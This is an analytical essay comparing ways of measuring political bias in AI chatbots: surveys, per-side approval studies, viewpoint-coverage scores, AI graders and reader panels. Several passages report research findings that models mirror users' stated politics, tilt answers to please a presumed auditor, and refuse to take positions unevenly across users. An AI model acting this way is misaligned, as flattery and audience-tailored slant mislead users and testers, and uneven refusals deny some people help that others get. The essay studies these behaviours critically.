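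The agreement between the parties is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a Democrat may say that an answer leans Democratic when she recognises her party's position in it, without thinking that anything in it is wrong. Both parties can therefore agree that an accurate answer leans one way. Hall accepts that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. The researchers plan to test questions on which the facts are clear. Harrison quotes Hall's suspicion that even the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as biased.

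### What Americans say when nobody shows them an answer

In national polls, by contrast, respondents have to rely on whatever they have used, read or heard. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that in April 2024, 63% of Americans weren't sure whether AI answers about politics were fair to Republicans. Only 23% of adults used language models at the time, so many respondents were judging something they had never tried.

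| Poll | Response | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, April 2024 | AI answers are mostly biased against Republicans | 36% | 15% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, April 2024 | AI answers are mostly biased against Democrats | 23% | 14% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information | 39% | 34% |

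The 2024 figures seem to reflect both party grievance and general suspicion of AI. Republicans were more likely to say AI was biased against their own party than against Democrats. But they were also more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against Democrats, which a belief that AI is liberal would not easily explain. Democrats were about equally likely to see bias against either party. DiGiuseppe and Robison later found a similar imbalance between the parties in beliefs about ChatGPT.

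The 2026 polls show little difference between the parties, but they measured trust and comfort, not which party people think AI favours. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to be accurate and unbiased about politics and current events. According to the article, the 39% and 34% in the table trust it "a great deal", but those figures probably include people with milder trust. The discomfort in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) might have nothing to do with bias, since many people would rather choose a candidate without AI's help.

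People are also divided over AI's neutrality when survey questions don't mention politics. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025), 39% said generative AI isn't a neutral tool, 35% said it is, and the rest were unsure. When YouGov (2026) asked how much people trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, 32% said a great deal or a fair amount and 56% said not much or not at all.

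A Democrat and a Republican who both distrust AI may do so for opposite reasons. Schaul notes that Trump's executive order on neutral AI led some Democrats to fear that chatbots would start to favour the right. Many conservatives think chatbots already favour the left. A poll that measures only trust would not distinguish between these concerns.

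## Whether people on both sides approve of an AI answer

A slant score can be close to zero even when readers on both sides are unhappy, because their complaints cancel out. Stray and colleagues avoid this by keeping each side's ratings separate. Their study, released in May 2026 with a public dataset called PARETO, covers 20 American policy issues. They collected ten questions on each issue, almost all from Reddit, and had AI models write eight answers to each, for a total of 1,600 answers.

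Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their own position on four issues and, for each issue, read one answer to somebody else's question. The answer was labeled only as written by "an AI", so a company's reputation can't explain differences between the models. Participants then rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", which the main results use. Ratings run from 0 to 1, with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5 and "agree" at 0.75.

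### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They call this standard maximum equal approval. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval from each side. The neutral answer y* is then

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

P(x) is the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. A company has no reason to choose an answer that is off the frontier, even if both sides approve of it equally.

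The table gives averages over all 20 issues. The last two columns count the issues on which each kind of answer was on the frontier and the issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Closest to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
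| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

The gap in approval between the two sides is 0.01 for both Grok's default answers and the balanced ones, so a test that measured only the gap would rank them equal. But the balanced answers score 0.08 higher with both sides, so on these averages Grok's default answers are off the frontier. GPT's default answers are on it because liberals approve of them more than of the balanced ones, but they are less even, with a gap of 0.12.

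Grok's average gap is also small partly because gaps on different topics ran in opposite directions and offset each other. Its answers on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income did better with liberals, while those on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy did better with conservatives. The small average therefore doesn't mean that both sides found Grok even-handed on each topic.

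The two GPT rows give the cleanest comparison because the same model wrote both sets of answers. Replacing the default answer with the balanced one raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals. That fits the earlier finding that Republicans noticed the most improvement when models were told to be neutral.

On every issue, at least one of the eight answers scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on hate speech and school vouchers the best answers reached 0.70. Approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and healthcare. These scores are decent but not high, since an average of 0.68 is still short of "agree". On eight of the 20 issues, a default answer came closest to the standard, so a model doesn't always need a strict format with one paragraph per side.

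If small changes in wording can shift approval by small amounts, then in theory each question has exactly one level of approval that is equal on both sides and as high as possible. The researchers could only pick the best of the eight answers they had, and someone may be able to write a better one. They also tried ranking the answers by the ratio of the two sides' scores, or by the lower score, instead of by the difference. The balanced answer scored best on 12 issues each time.

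When Stray first proposed the idea in 2025, he based it on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and "approval" meant only that a text fairly included people's views, not that it was the text they wanted. The main statement in the 2026 study is closer to that second meaning. It is probably a harder test of balance, because a supporter of the death penalty can accept that an answer treats her side fairly and still not approve of it.

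He also guessed that on a question as divisive as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, only 20% of each side might approve of even the best possible answer. The later study's higher scores don't refute this guess, because all 20 of its issues are domestic.

### Who the two sides are

Stray and colleagues define the sides separately for each issue, whereas Westwood and colleagues asked which party an answer favoured. This matters for the death penalty and labour unions, because participants' positions on them were only loosely related to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. The "conservative side" in the table therefore includes anyone who favours the death penalty, even if they are liberal on every other issue.

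One objection to giving both sides equal weight is that it preserves any existing inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weighting gives a smaller side more weight per person, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. They also think the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides using and trusting the same source, and that openly favouring one side would defeat that purpose.

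The point about trust is good if trust is what a company wants from neutrality. The point about smaller groups is less convincing. There are few transgender athletes, but many other people share their position on who may compete, so the athletes' own approval barely affects that group's average. The standard protects people with minority opinions, who are not always the people a policy affects most.

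### What balance costs

Participants liked a balanced answer less than one that argued their own side's case. The average rating fell from 0.74 to 0.68 on the conservative side and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the liberal side, or about 8% each. But they liked the balanced answer far more than one that argued the other side's case, which they rated below 0.5.

A company that doesn't know which side a user is on therefore does better with balanced answers. If its users were evenly divided, always arguing the conservative side would score an average of (0.74 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.61, and so would always arguing the liberal side. The balanced answer would score about 0.69. If the company could guess each user's side, it could score about 0.75 by agreeing with everyone. Flattering users would add only about 0.06, though that might still tempt a company that competes for them.

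The drop in approval varied a good deal between issues. When the answer gave both sides instead of arguing only theirs, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues say the balanced answers were not biased, because each side always got one paragraph. They attribute these drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all.

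That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. A one-sided answer could use all of its roughly 150 words to make the reader's case, while a balanced answer had to fit both cases into the same space. Some readers may have disliked the balanced answer because it left out arguments they wanted to see. But the balanced answers had equally little space on every issue, so this can't easily explain why the results for abortion were so much worse than the rest. GPT might also have picked weak arguments against abortion. A study could separate these explanations by adding a one-sided answer as short as a single paragraph of the balanced one, and by asking opponents of abortion to write the paragraph for their side.

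The figures for single issues are also less certain than the averages. If the survey showed all the answers equally often, only about 90 people on each side of an issue rated its balanced answers. The researchers singled out two large drops from 40 combinations of issue and side, and chance tends to exaggerate results chosen for their size.

A reader who thinks abortion is killing may see any paragraph defending it as false balance. Under maximum equal approval, such objections are expected, and the best answer is the one that loses the least approval.

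### Why ratings of fairness hardly changed

Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% on average when an answer gave both sides instead of taking the reader's side. This could mean that people who would rather hear their own case still recognise a balanced answer as fair.

Participants rated an argument for their own side about as fair as a balanced answer, which is odd because most people would say that a text giving both sides is fairer than a text giving one. The result fits Vallone and colleagues' view that partisans think nearly all the good arguments are on their own side.

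Responses to all seven statements tended to rise and fall together. Earlier research on news similarly found that people who like an article also tend to call it accurate, balanced and complete. A fairness rating therefore partly measures how much the reader liked the answer, and a company shouldn't treat it as a careful judgement of the text.

One of the statements, "This AI response is biased against my view", comes close to measuring the hostile media effect. The researchers reversed its scores, so a high score meant little perceived bias. Balanced answers averaged above 0.60 with both sides on every statement, including this one, so the typical participant leaned towards saying that the balanced answer was not biased against them. These averages combine people with mild and strong opinions, whereas the Stanford students who saw news coverage as hostile were strongly committed. Still,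 if people usually responded to balanced AI answers with suspicion, both sides should have averaged below 0.5 on this statement.

Trust in the AI and willingness to use it again also rose with approval, although participants agreed less with the statements about trust and reuse than with most of the others. Stray and colleagues think this suggests that a neutral AI could succeed commercially.

### What readers wrote

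Participants also had to explain in at least 60 characters what they liked or disliked. Stray and colleagues examined comments from people whose average rating over the seven statements was very high (0.75 or more) or very low (0.25 or less). They used GPT-5 to help list common reasons, edited the lists by hand, and had a smaller model label each comment.

| | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
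| Very high ratings | 37% | 34% | 42% |
| Very low ratings | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Reasons for very low ratings: | | | |
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

One participant who opposed school vouchers rejected the balanced answer because "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were more common about balanced answers than about defaults, but still rare. Only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, and 10% of those came with this kind of complaint. That is 0.4% of all ratings of balanced answers, or around 15 comments if the survey showed all eight kinds of answer equally often.

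More often, people who strongly disliked a balanced answer said it was one-sided, even though it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. They made up 45% of those who strongly disliked a balanced answer and nearly 2% of everyone who read one. Some may have been right, since equal length doesn't guarantee equally good arguments. Others were probably showing the hostile media effect. The labels can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the labelling model was given only the comment and not the answer.

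These percentages leave out mildly annoyed readers, so they understate how many had some objection. But they suggest that strong hostility to balance is uncommon, and that hardly anyone expresses it as a complaint about false balance.

Among people who strongly liked a balanced answer, 66% praised its balance in their comments, and 40% praised its impartiality even though it didn't support their view. They were less likely than people who liked default answers to praise factual accuracy (13% versus 24%) or supporting evidence (3% versus 10%). A model with room for only a few sentences per side will probably leave out the evidence first.

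Some readers want an answer that takes a position. Of the people who strongly liked a default answer, 20% said one reason was that it took a reasoned stance, and one was pleased that Grok had "immediately stated it's answer" on gun control. They resemble the participants in Silver and Shaw's experiments who trusted someone who openly disagreed with them more than someone who declined to take a side. However, people who praise an answer for taking a stance may simply agree with that stance.

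### Politically charged questions

For each issue, Stray and colleagues chose two neutral questions and, from each side, two mildly charged and two strongly charged ones. One mildly charged question is "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" A strongly charged one, on deportation, is whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour who slammed the door while speaking Spanish.

Participants approved significantly less of answers to mildly or strongly charged questions than of answers to neutral ones, especially when they were default answers. OpenAI's test had a similar result, but its grader was an AI. Here people rated the answers, so tests with neutrally worded questions probably make chatbots look better than they seem to users who already have an opinion.

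The models might have answered charged questions less evenly. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief, and charged questions usually reveal one. Stray and colleagues didn't count the viewpoints in the models' answers, so applying that finding to their study is a guess.

The questions may also have annoyed the participants, who hadn't written them. A supporter of affirmative action who has just read a question calling it racist may be less likely to approve of any answer. In real use, the person who reads the answer is the person who asked. Someone who asks a loaded question might react more strongly to a balanced answer than a bystander would, because the answer doesn't support the view they just expressed.

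### What the study did not test

Stray and colleagues mention refusal as a possible form of neutrality, but they didn't include it as a separate kind of answer, nor did they include an answer that only declined to give an opinion. The high approval they found was for a text with two arguments in it, so their results can't show whether people would approve of a text with none, or whether they suspect concealed opposition when a chatbot won't take a side.

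GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers. It first wrote a forceful argument for each side, then condensed both into one answer. This may be why the arguments satisfied people, and a chatbot that is only told to be balanced might do worse. The default answers also differ slightly from what users see, because the researchers limited them to 150 words, removed the formatting and switched off the models' reasoning, the extra working a model can do before it answers.

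All the participants were American members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Women and younger adults were overrepresented. Conservatives were harder to recruit, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to get enough of them. Conservatives who take surveys on Prolific may well be friendlier to AI than those who don't.

Stray and colleagues also concede that people may approve of an answer that isn't true. They still expect their standard to make models more accurate, because people will object to weak arguments for their own side and to misleading arguments for the other. That may work when someone on either side knows the facts, but it would fail if both sides shared a mistake, or if people approved of a familiar but false argument because it was their own side's.

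### Counting viewpoints instead of sides

An answer could satisfy the average supporter and the average opponent of the death penalty and still ignore people who would keep it only for terrorism, or who object only to its cost. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes that a model could give all the reasonable answers when a question has no single correct one. It calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of views that public debate treats as acceptable. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population holds it.

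Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, of which 15 came from the study by Westwood and colleagues and 45 were about subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant wrote down their own view on three questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, or "mostly represented". Then

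coverage = (number of viewpoints the answer covers) / (number of viewpoints found)

The study found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so its coverage was 2/6 = 0.33. About 61% of participants held the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held the second, a mixed position. When each viewpoint is weighted by the number of people who hold it, o4-mini's score is 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

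The eight models averaged between about 0.35 and 0.41 across all 60 questions, and between 0.22 and 0.36 on the 15 political ones. A hypothetical model that combined the successes of all eight would have reached only 0.69 across the 60 questions.

These scores look much worse than the approval scores in Stray and colleagues' study, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. A rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Stray and colleagues had used 0.75 as the cutoff for covering a side, their balanced answer, which averaged 0.68 and 0.69, would have covered neither. The studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that many people find AI answers acceptable without feeling fully represented.

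The number of viewpoints also depends heavily on the grouping method. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found nine viewpoints on the death penalty, 17 on defunding the police and 19 on firing government workers. No short answer could cover 17 or 19 viewpoints, and some of them may be one person's unusual pattern of votes. On the death penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of the nine viewpoints, but those two accounted for only 3.3% of participants. About 60 people answered each question, so that is one person per viewpoint. The weighted score is less sensitive to this problem.

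Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that a generic, centrist answer can avoid looking slanted while omitting minority views, and that a model that includes more views may look more biased. Seven of the models in their study had also appeared in Westwood and colleagues' study. Among these, the ones that readers had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Readers had ranked o4-mini as the second most slanted model, but it covered the most viewpoints on the political questions.

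With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. It is also based on different models' default answers, so it doesn't show that making an answer more balanced would reduce its coverage. Adding a paragraph for a missing side would more likely increase coverage.

A model can raise its coverage score by listing more and more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or consider defensible. Suppose people hold nine views on the death penalty, and an answer presents twelve, six of which are among the nine. Its coverage is 6/9, or 0.67, but its validity is only 6/12, or 0.5. Rewarding a model for coverage alone would encourage it to invent positions that nobody holds.

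## Where tests of the text and judgements of readers disagree

In November 2025 Grok 4 scored 96% on Paired Prompts, Anthropic's test of whether a model helps both political sides equally well. That was slightly better than Claude's score, Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. At about the same time, Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that American readers had rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. In 2026, Stray and colleagues found that conservatives and liberals approved of Grok's answers almost equally.

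### Four brands on three measures

In the last column of this table, a negative number means that the liberal side approved of the default answers more than the conservative side did.

| Brand | Paired Prompts, November 2025 | Slant that readers saw, 2025 | Approval gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% (2.5 Pro) | Close to neutral in both runs | −0.07 (3 Flash Preview) |
| Grok | 96% (Grok 4) | Second furthest left in the first run, furthest left in the second | −0.01 (Grok 4.1) |
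| Claude | 94% and 95% (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1) | Left in both runs | −0.06 (Opus 4.6) |
| GPT | 89% (GPT-5) | Furthest left in the first run, left in the second | −0.12 (GPT-5.4) |

The measures agree fairly well except on Grok. GPT comes last on Paired Prompts and has the largest approval gap, and OpenAI's models also looked the most slanted to readers in the first run. Anthropic treated the other three brands as about equal, so their order in the first column means little.

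Differences in dates could explain some of the disagreement, since no brand has the same version in the first and last columns. Where versions can be matched more closely, the tests and readers agree on Gemini and Llama but not on Grok. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on Paired Prompts, and readers in the first run gave it a slant score of only −0.02. Llama 4 Maverick did worst on Paired Prompts, at 66%, and Stray and colleagues found an approval gap of −0.10 for a Llama Maverick model, the second largest gap among the default answers. For Grok, readers probably saw the version that scored 96%, because the second reader run covered models available in late summer 2025, when Grok 4 was current.

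A new version of Grok could still explain why it did better with conservatives in 2026. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Timoneda warns that a single bias score can miss such a change because the model's average position may stay the same.

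Grok's first two results can both be right, because a model can argue either side well when asked and still lean one way when it isn't. Most Paired Prompts tasks ask a model to argue for a side, while readers in 2025 judged what Grok wrote when nobody had asked it to take one. The small approval gap in 2026 doesn't show that Grok had stopped leaning, because it leaned in different directions on different topics.

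### AI graders, other AI graders and people

Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay on abolishing the death penalty and gets one. Another asks for an essay on keeping it and is told that the issue is complex and that people have different perspectives. The AI has helped only the user who wanted the case for abolition, even though its reply to the other sounds neutral.

Anthropic found pairs like this when it tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed them as even-handed, while Claude failed them. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both users got help but one got noticeably deeper arguments or better evidence. Part of the difference may be technical, because Anthropic could see the probability Claude assigned to each grade but got only the grade itself from GPT-5, so it couldn't set the pass mark at exactly the same point for both. Still,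 on these pairs the graders seem to have applied different standards for whether sounding neutral is enough to count as even-handed.

Hall writes in his essay that AI graders' ratings of political bias also "frequently diverge" from how Americans see the same content. His evidence is a 2025 study with Westwood and Grimmer, which found that language models are poor at judging whether a person would see another model's answer as biased. Hall's essay doesn't give the rate or direction of these errors. Without that information, we can't tell whether the graders still rank models correctly, as they would if they were equally harsh on all of them, or rank them wrongly because they overlook a particular kind of slant.

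*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* does give a figure, though for a much smaller test. Three AI judges and three human volunteers rated how far left or right 100 answers leaned, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.626. The AI ratings therefore account for about 39% of the variation in the human ones (0.626 squared). The researchers chose the type of answer on which the AI judges agreed with each other least, so the match may be better for other types. The volunteers came from the researchers' own lab, and the general public might agree with the AI judges either less or more than they did.

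According to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), two people scoring an answer for bias differed by about as much as a person and an AI judge did, so the AI may not be at fault every time it disagrees with a person. Averaging scores helps less with an AI judge, though. If 18 people judge an answer, many of their individual quirks cancel out, whereas running one AI judge 18 times would mostly repeat the same errors.

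In the same study, people tended to rate answers as more biased than the AI judge did when the judge's bias rating was low, and as slightly less biased when it was high. Random noise in the ratings would produce some of that pattern by itself. Even so, a company whose AI judge detects almost no bias should probably expect readers to see a little more.

AI graders don't necessarily miss left-wing slant, even if the models themselves lean left. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A grader that made the same errors would report left-wing slant in neutral text and miss strong right-wing slant. Paired Prompts may avoid some of these errors because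 its grader compares two responses instead of placing either on a political scale.

One possible remedy is to fit the AI grader to human judgements before using it. Goldfarb and colleagues, including Hall, had experts label AI answers about the news for neutrality, then adjusted an AI grader to match those labels as closely as possible. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the experts' consensus, the grader had an F1 score of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses.

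That's a good result, but it only shows agreement with experts. An expert might approve of an answer that a committed supporter of the death penalty finds insulting. The same method could use labels from ordinary readers on each side. Hall has made a similar suggestion, that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train AI models on their responses. In a May 2025 interview with Harrison, Hall said AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

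### How the set-up changed the Washington Post's result

Schaul's 2026 test for the Washington Post shows how much a result can depend on instructions unrelated to politics. He told the models to limit each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, and not mention the instructions or "give the essay a title".

The LessWrong critic who objected to the word limit also repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing these conditions in stages. The first row below gives Schaul's figures, and the others come from the re-run. With Schaul's instructions, the re-run got similar results (38% for Claude).

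| Set-up | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All of the Post's instructions | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, removing the word limit made less difference (18 percentage points) than removing the other instructions (28 points), although removing them in another order might change the split. The critic suspected the word "essay", because essays usually argue for one side. Rewording the sentence containing it seemed to help, but the difference was within the margin of error.

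In the last step, the critic left the answers unchanged but kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning position and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded the question about conquering territory for resources, for example. Judging by the percentages, it removed 55 of 150 answers, and in 36 of those 55 GPT-5.5 had given only the left-leaning side. Excluding such questions is reasonable for studying how models handle live disputes, since few people would call a model biased for not making a case for conquest.

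Schaul says that the 2025 reader study used the same instructions apart from a longer word limit, so its readers may also have judged "essays" that were more one-sided than ordinary chatbot answers. Some of its questions were also loaded. One asks whether the government should decide what colleges teach or whether academic freedom should prevail, but most conservatives wouldn't describe themselves as opponents of academic freedom. Even if readers were right that the answers leaned left, the same models might have leaned less in normal use.

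The re-run doesn't show that the lean was an artefact, though. Two newer AI models also scored the answers more strictly, checking for any preference between the sides. With the instructions and the fringe questions removed, 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers included arguments from both left and right, but 72.6% still showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers leaned only moderately.

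An answer can therefore count as balanced because it mentions both sides, even when a reader correctly notices which one it prefers. In the re-run, many of the AI graders' disagreements were over answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. One grader tended to count these answers as covering both sides, and the other didn't.

Even Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in Schaul's test. Schaul connected to the models directly and supplied his own system prompt, so the test might have removed any conservatism that comes from Gab's system prompt. People who use the models through the models' own apps may get different answers.

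Testing models in long conversations can produce yet another ranking. The evaluation company Vetto had an AI play the user in conversations of 26 to 30 messages designed to test the model's neutrality under pressure, and a panel of four models judged the results. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini had been the most balanced brand in Schaul's test, where Grok's one-sided answers leaned left more often than right. Staying neutral through a long conversation is apparently a different skill from giving both sides in 30 words. Tests of the text can therefore disagree with one another about as much as any of them disagrees with readers.

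### Whom the model thinks it is talking to

A model may also change its answer depending on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions from political surveys in April 2026. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time.

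The researchers then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the sentence named a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to between 85% and 93%. The models' answers moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

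A model that already gives the Democratic answer to three questions out of four has little room to move further left, which explains some of the difference. Törnberg and Schimmel think another reason is that the models by default answer as if the person asking wants a Democratic answer. When asked which option an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for an avowed progressive and 19% for a conservative. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

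On this account, part of the left-wing lean in such tests comes from models trying to please the tester. The evidence that models adapt to a stated identity is strong. The evidence that the imagined academic causes the lean is weaker, because other askers got similar answers. A student doing civics homework got nearly the same answers as an anonymous asker, and a retiree and an "ordinary American" got answers only slightly further right, a shift less than a tenth as large as the conservative Republican's. Models seem to lean left for most people who don't mention their politics. (Two of those three characters were filling in a survey, however, so a model might still have imagined a pollster behind them.)

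This could explain why a user's complaint doesn't match a test score or a panel's verdict. The Paired Prompts test, the Post's test and the 2025 reader study all used answers written for no particular user. A Republican who has told a chatbot about her politics may get a different answer, quite possibly one she likes better. But few people describe themselves as bluntly as in that sentence, and in the Algorithms+Elections Project's experiment, ChatGPT's memory of real users barely changed its answers.

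Timoneda's experiment is closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The models were allowed to take no position, which Timoneda counted as a refusal. On abortion, GPT engaged with every user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused every user. Claude took a position with almost nobody except strongly conservative users. It did so with them 35% of the time, but did not adapt its position to suit them.

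Claude might therefore tell a strong conservative its position on abortion but decline to give one to a liberal friend who asks the same question. A text-based test can't detect this unevenness if its prompts don't identify the user, and neither can a panel that reads answers written for an anonymous user. The two friends could detect it by comparing their answers. All six systems took the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion isn't due to an inability to take sides.

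### Milder words that people don't notice

OpenAI's five axes penalise wording such as dismissive scare quotes. A company can easily fix wording, but readers may not care much about it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst had OpenAI's o3-mini soften the ten MSNBC opinion headlines that conservatives trusted least from a pool of 20. For example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission" in "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate".

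In the first experiment, 176 Republicans rated a mix of original and softened headlines. The researchers also created 176 simulated readers by giving o3-mini each participant's age, gender, race and answers about media trust and political identity. The table shows how much softening changed the average rating.

| Rating | Republicans | Simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-conservative bias (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.44 |
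| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Open to considering the perspective (1 to 7) | +0.04 | +0.29 |

The changes were all statistically significant among the simulated Republicans, but none were among the real ones. The researchers repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and got the same false prediction each time. The simulations also missed the main influence on people's trust, which was whether they had recently seen the topic in the news.

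However, people can see the difference when they get both versions at once. When another 100 conservatives rated the original and softened headlines side by side, they gave the originals an average of 63.1 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias and the softened ones 59.4, a small but statistically significant gap. This is a reason to be careful in comparing the two large reader studies, because Westwood and colleagues showed people two answers at a time, while Stray and colleagues showed them one, which is what a chatbot user normally sees.

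The second experiment allowed deeper changes to the headlines, such as saying that people viewed Trump's order as permitting discrimination, without asserting that it did. Conservatives found the reframed headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them, while liberals didn't turn against them. The simulated readers' ratings mostly moved in the same direction as real people's, though some moved too far, and three of the six models wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals.

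So the way a text presents a claim seems to matter more to opposing readers than how heated its adjectives are. The second set of instructions also asked for a "conservative communication style", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing a slant from the effect of tailoring a text to its audience. It also tested opinion headlines, which are very different from balanced answers. But the first result is a warning for any company that revises its chatbot's wording to raise an AI grader's score, because the score could improve without readers noticing any change.

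Stray and colleagues suggest automating their benchmark by replacing survey participants with simulated ones, once the simulation matches their existing survey results. Feroz and Kunst's experiments give reason for caution about this, and suggest that the simulation should also have to predict correctly when a change will make no difference.

### Comparing the measures fairly

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
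|---|---|---|
| Paired Prompts | Worse help for one side's requests | A lean when nobody has asked for a side |
| Counting the sides in an answer, as Schaul did | An answer that omits one side | A preference for one side in an answer that mentions both |
| Long simulated conversations, as at Vetto | Neutrality that gives way under pressure | Whether a real user would mind |
| Readers' ratings of slant | A lean that no rubric lists | Whether the lean is justified by evidence, and complaints that cancel out |
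| Approval scores for each side | An answer that one side likes much less | Whether the slant, the content or something else put people off |

A fair comparison would apply several of these measures to the same answers. Stray and colleagues have already done the expensive part by collecting ratings of 1,600 answers from both sides of each issue. AI graders could score those answers on OpenAI's axes, or predict each side's approval, without seeing the human ratings. Paired Prompts would take more work because it compares matching requests, though the questions that lean "for" and "against" on each issue might serve as rough pairs.

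The dataset contains 29,736 sets of ratings, about 19 per answer, with nine or so from each side. That is enough to compare kinds of answer, but the score of any single answer is quite uncertain. Researchers would need to allow for this before blaming the graders. They could split the readers on each side into two groups and see how well one group's averages predict the other's. If the two sets of averages correlate at only 0.6, say, an AI grader whose scores also correlate with readers' averages at 0.6 is doing about as well as another group of readers would.

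It also lacks some of the types of answer that matter most here. A new study should add refusals, answers that withhold only an opinion, and answers that mention both sides but subtly favor one. It should record each model's exact version and system prompt, and vary whether the question reveals the asker's politics. Some readers should see one answer and others a pair, to test how much of the slant they report depends on having a second answer for comparison.

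Some participants should rate answers to their own requests. Someone who asked for an essay in favour of the death penalty and got a paragraph about how complex the issue is will judge that paragraph differently from a stranger who is paid to rate it.

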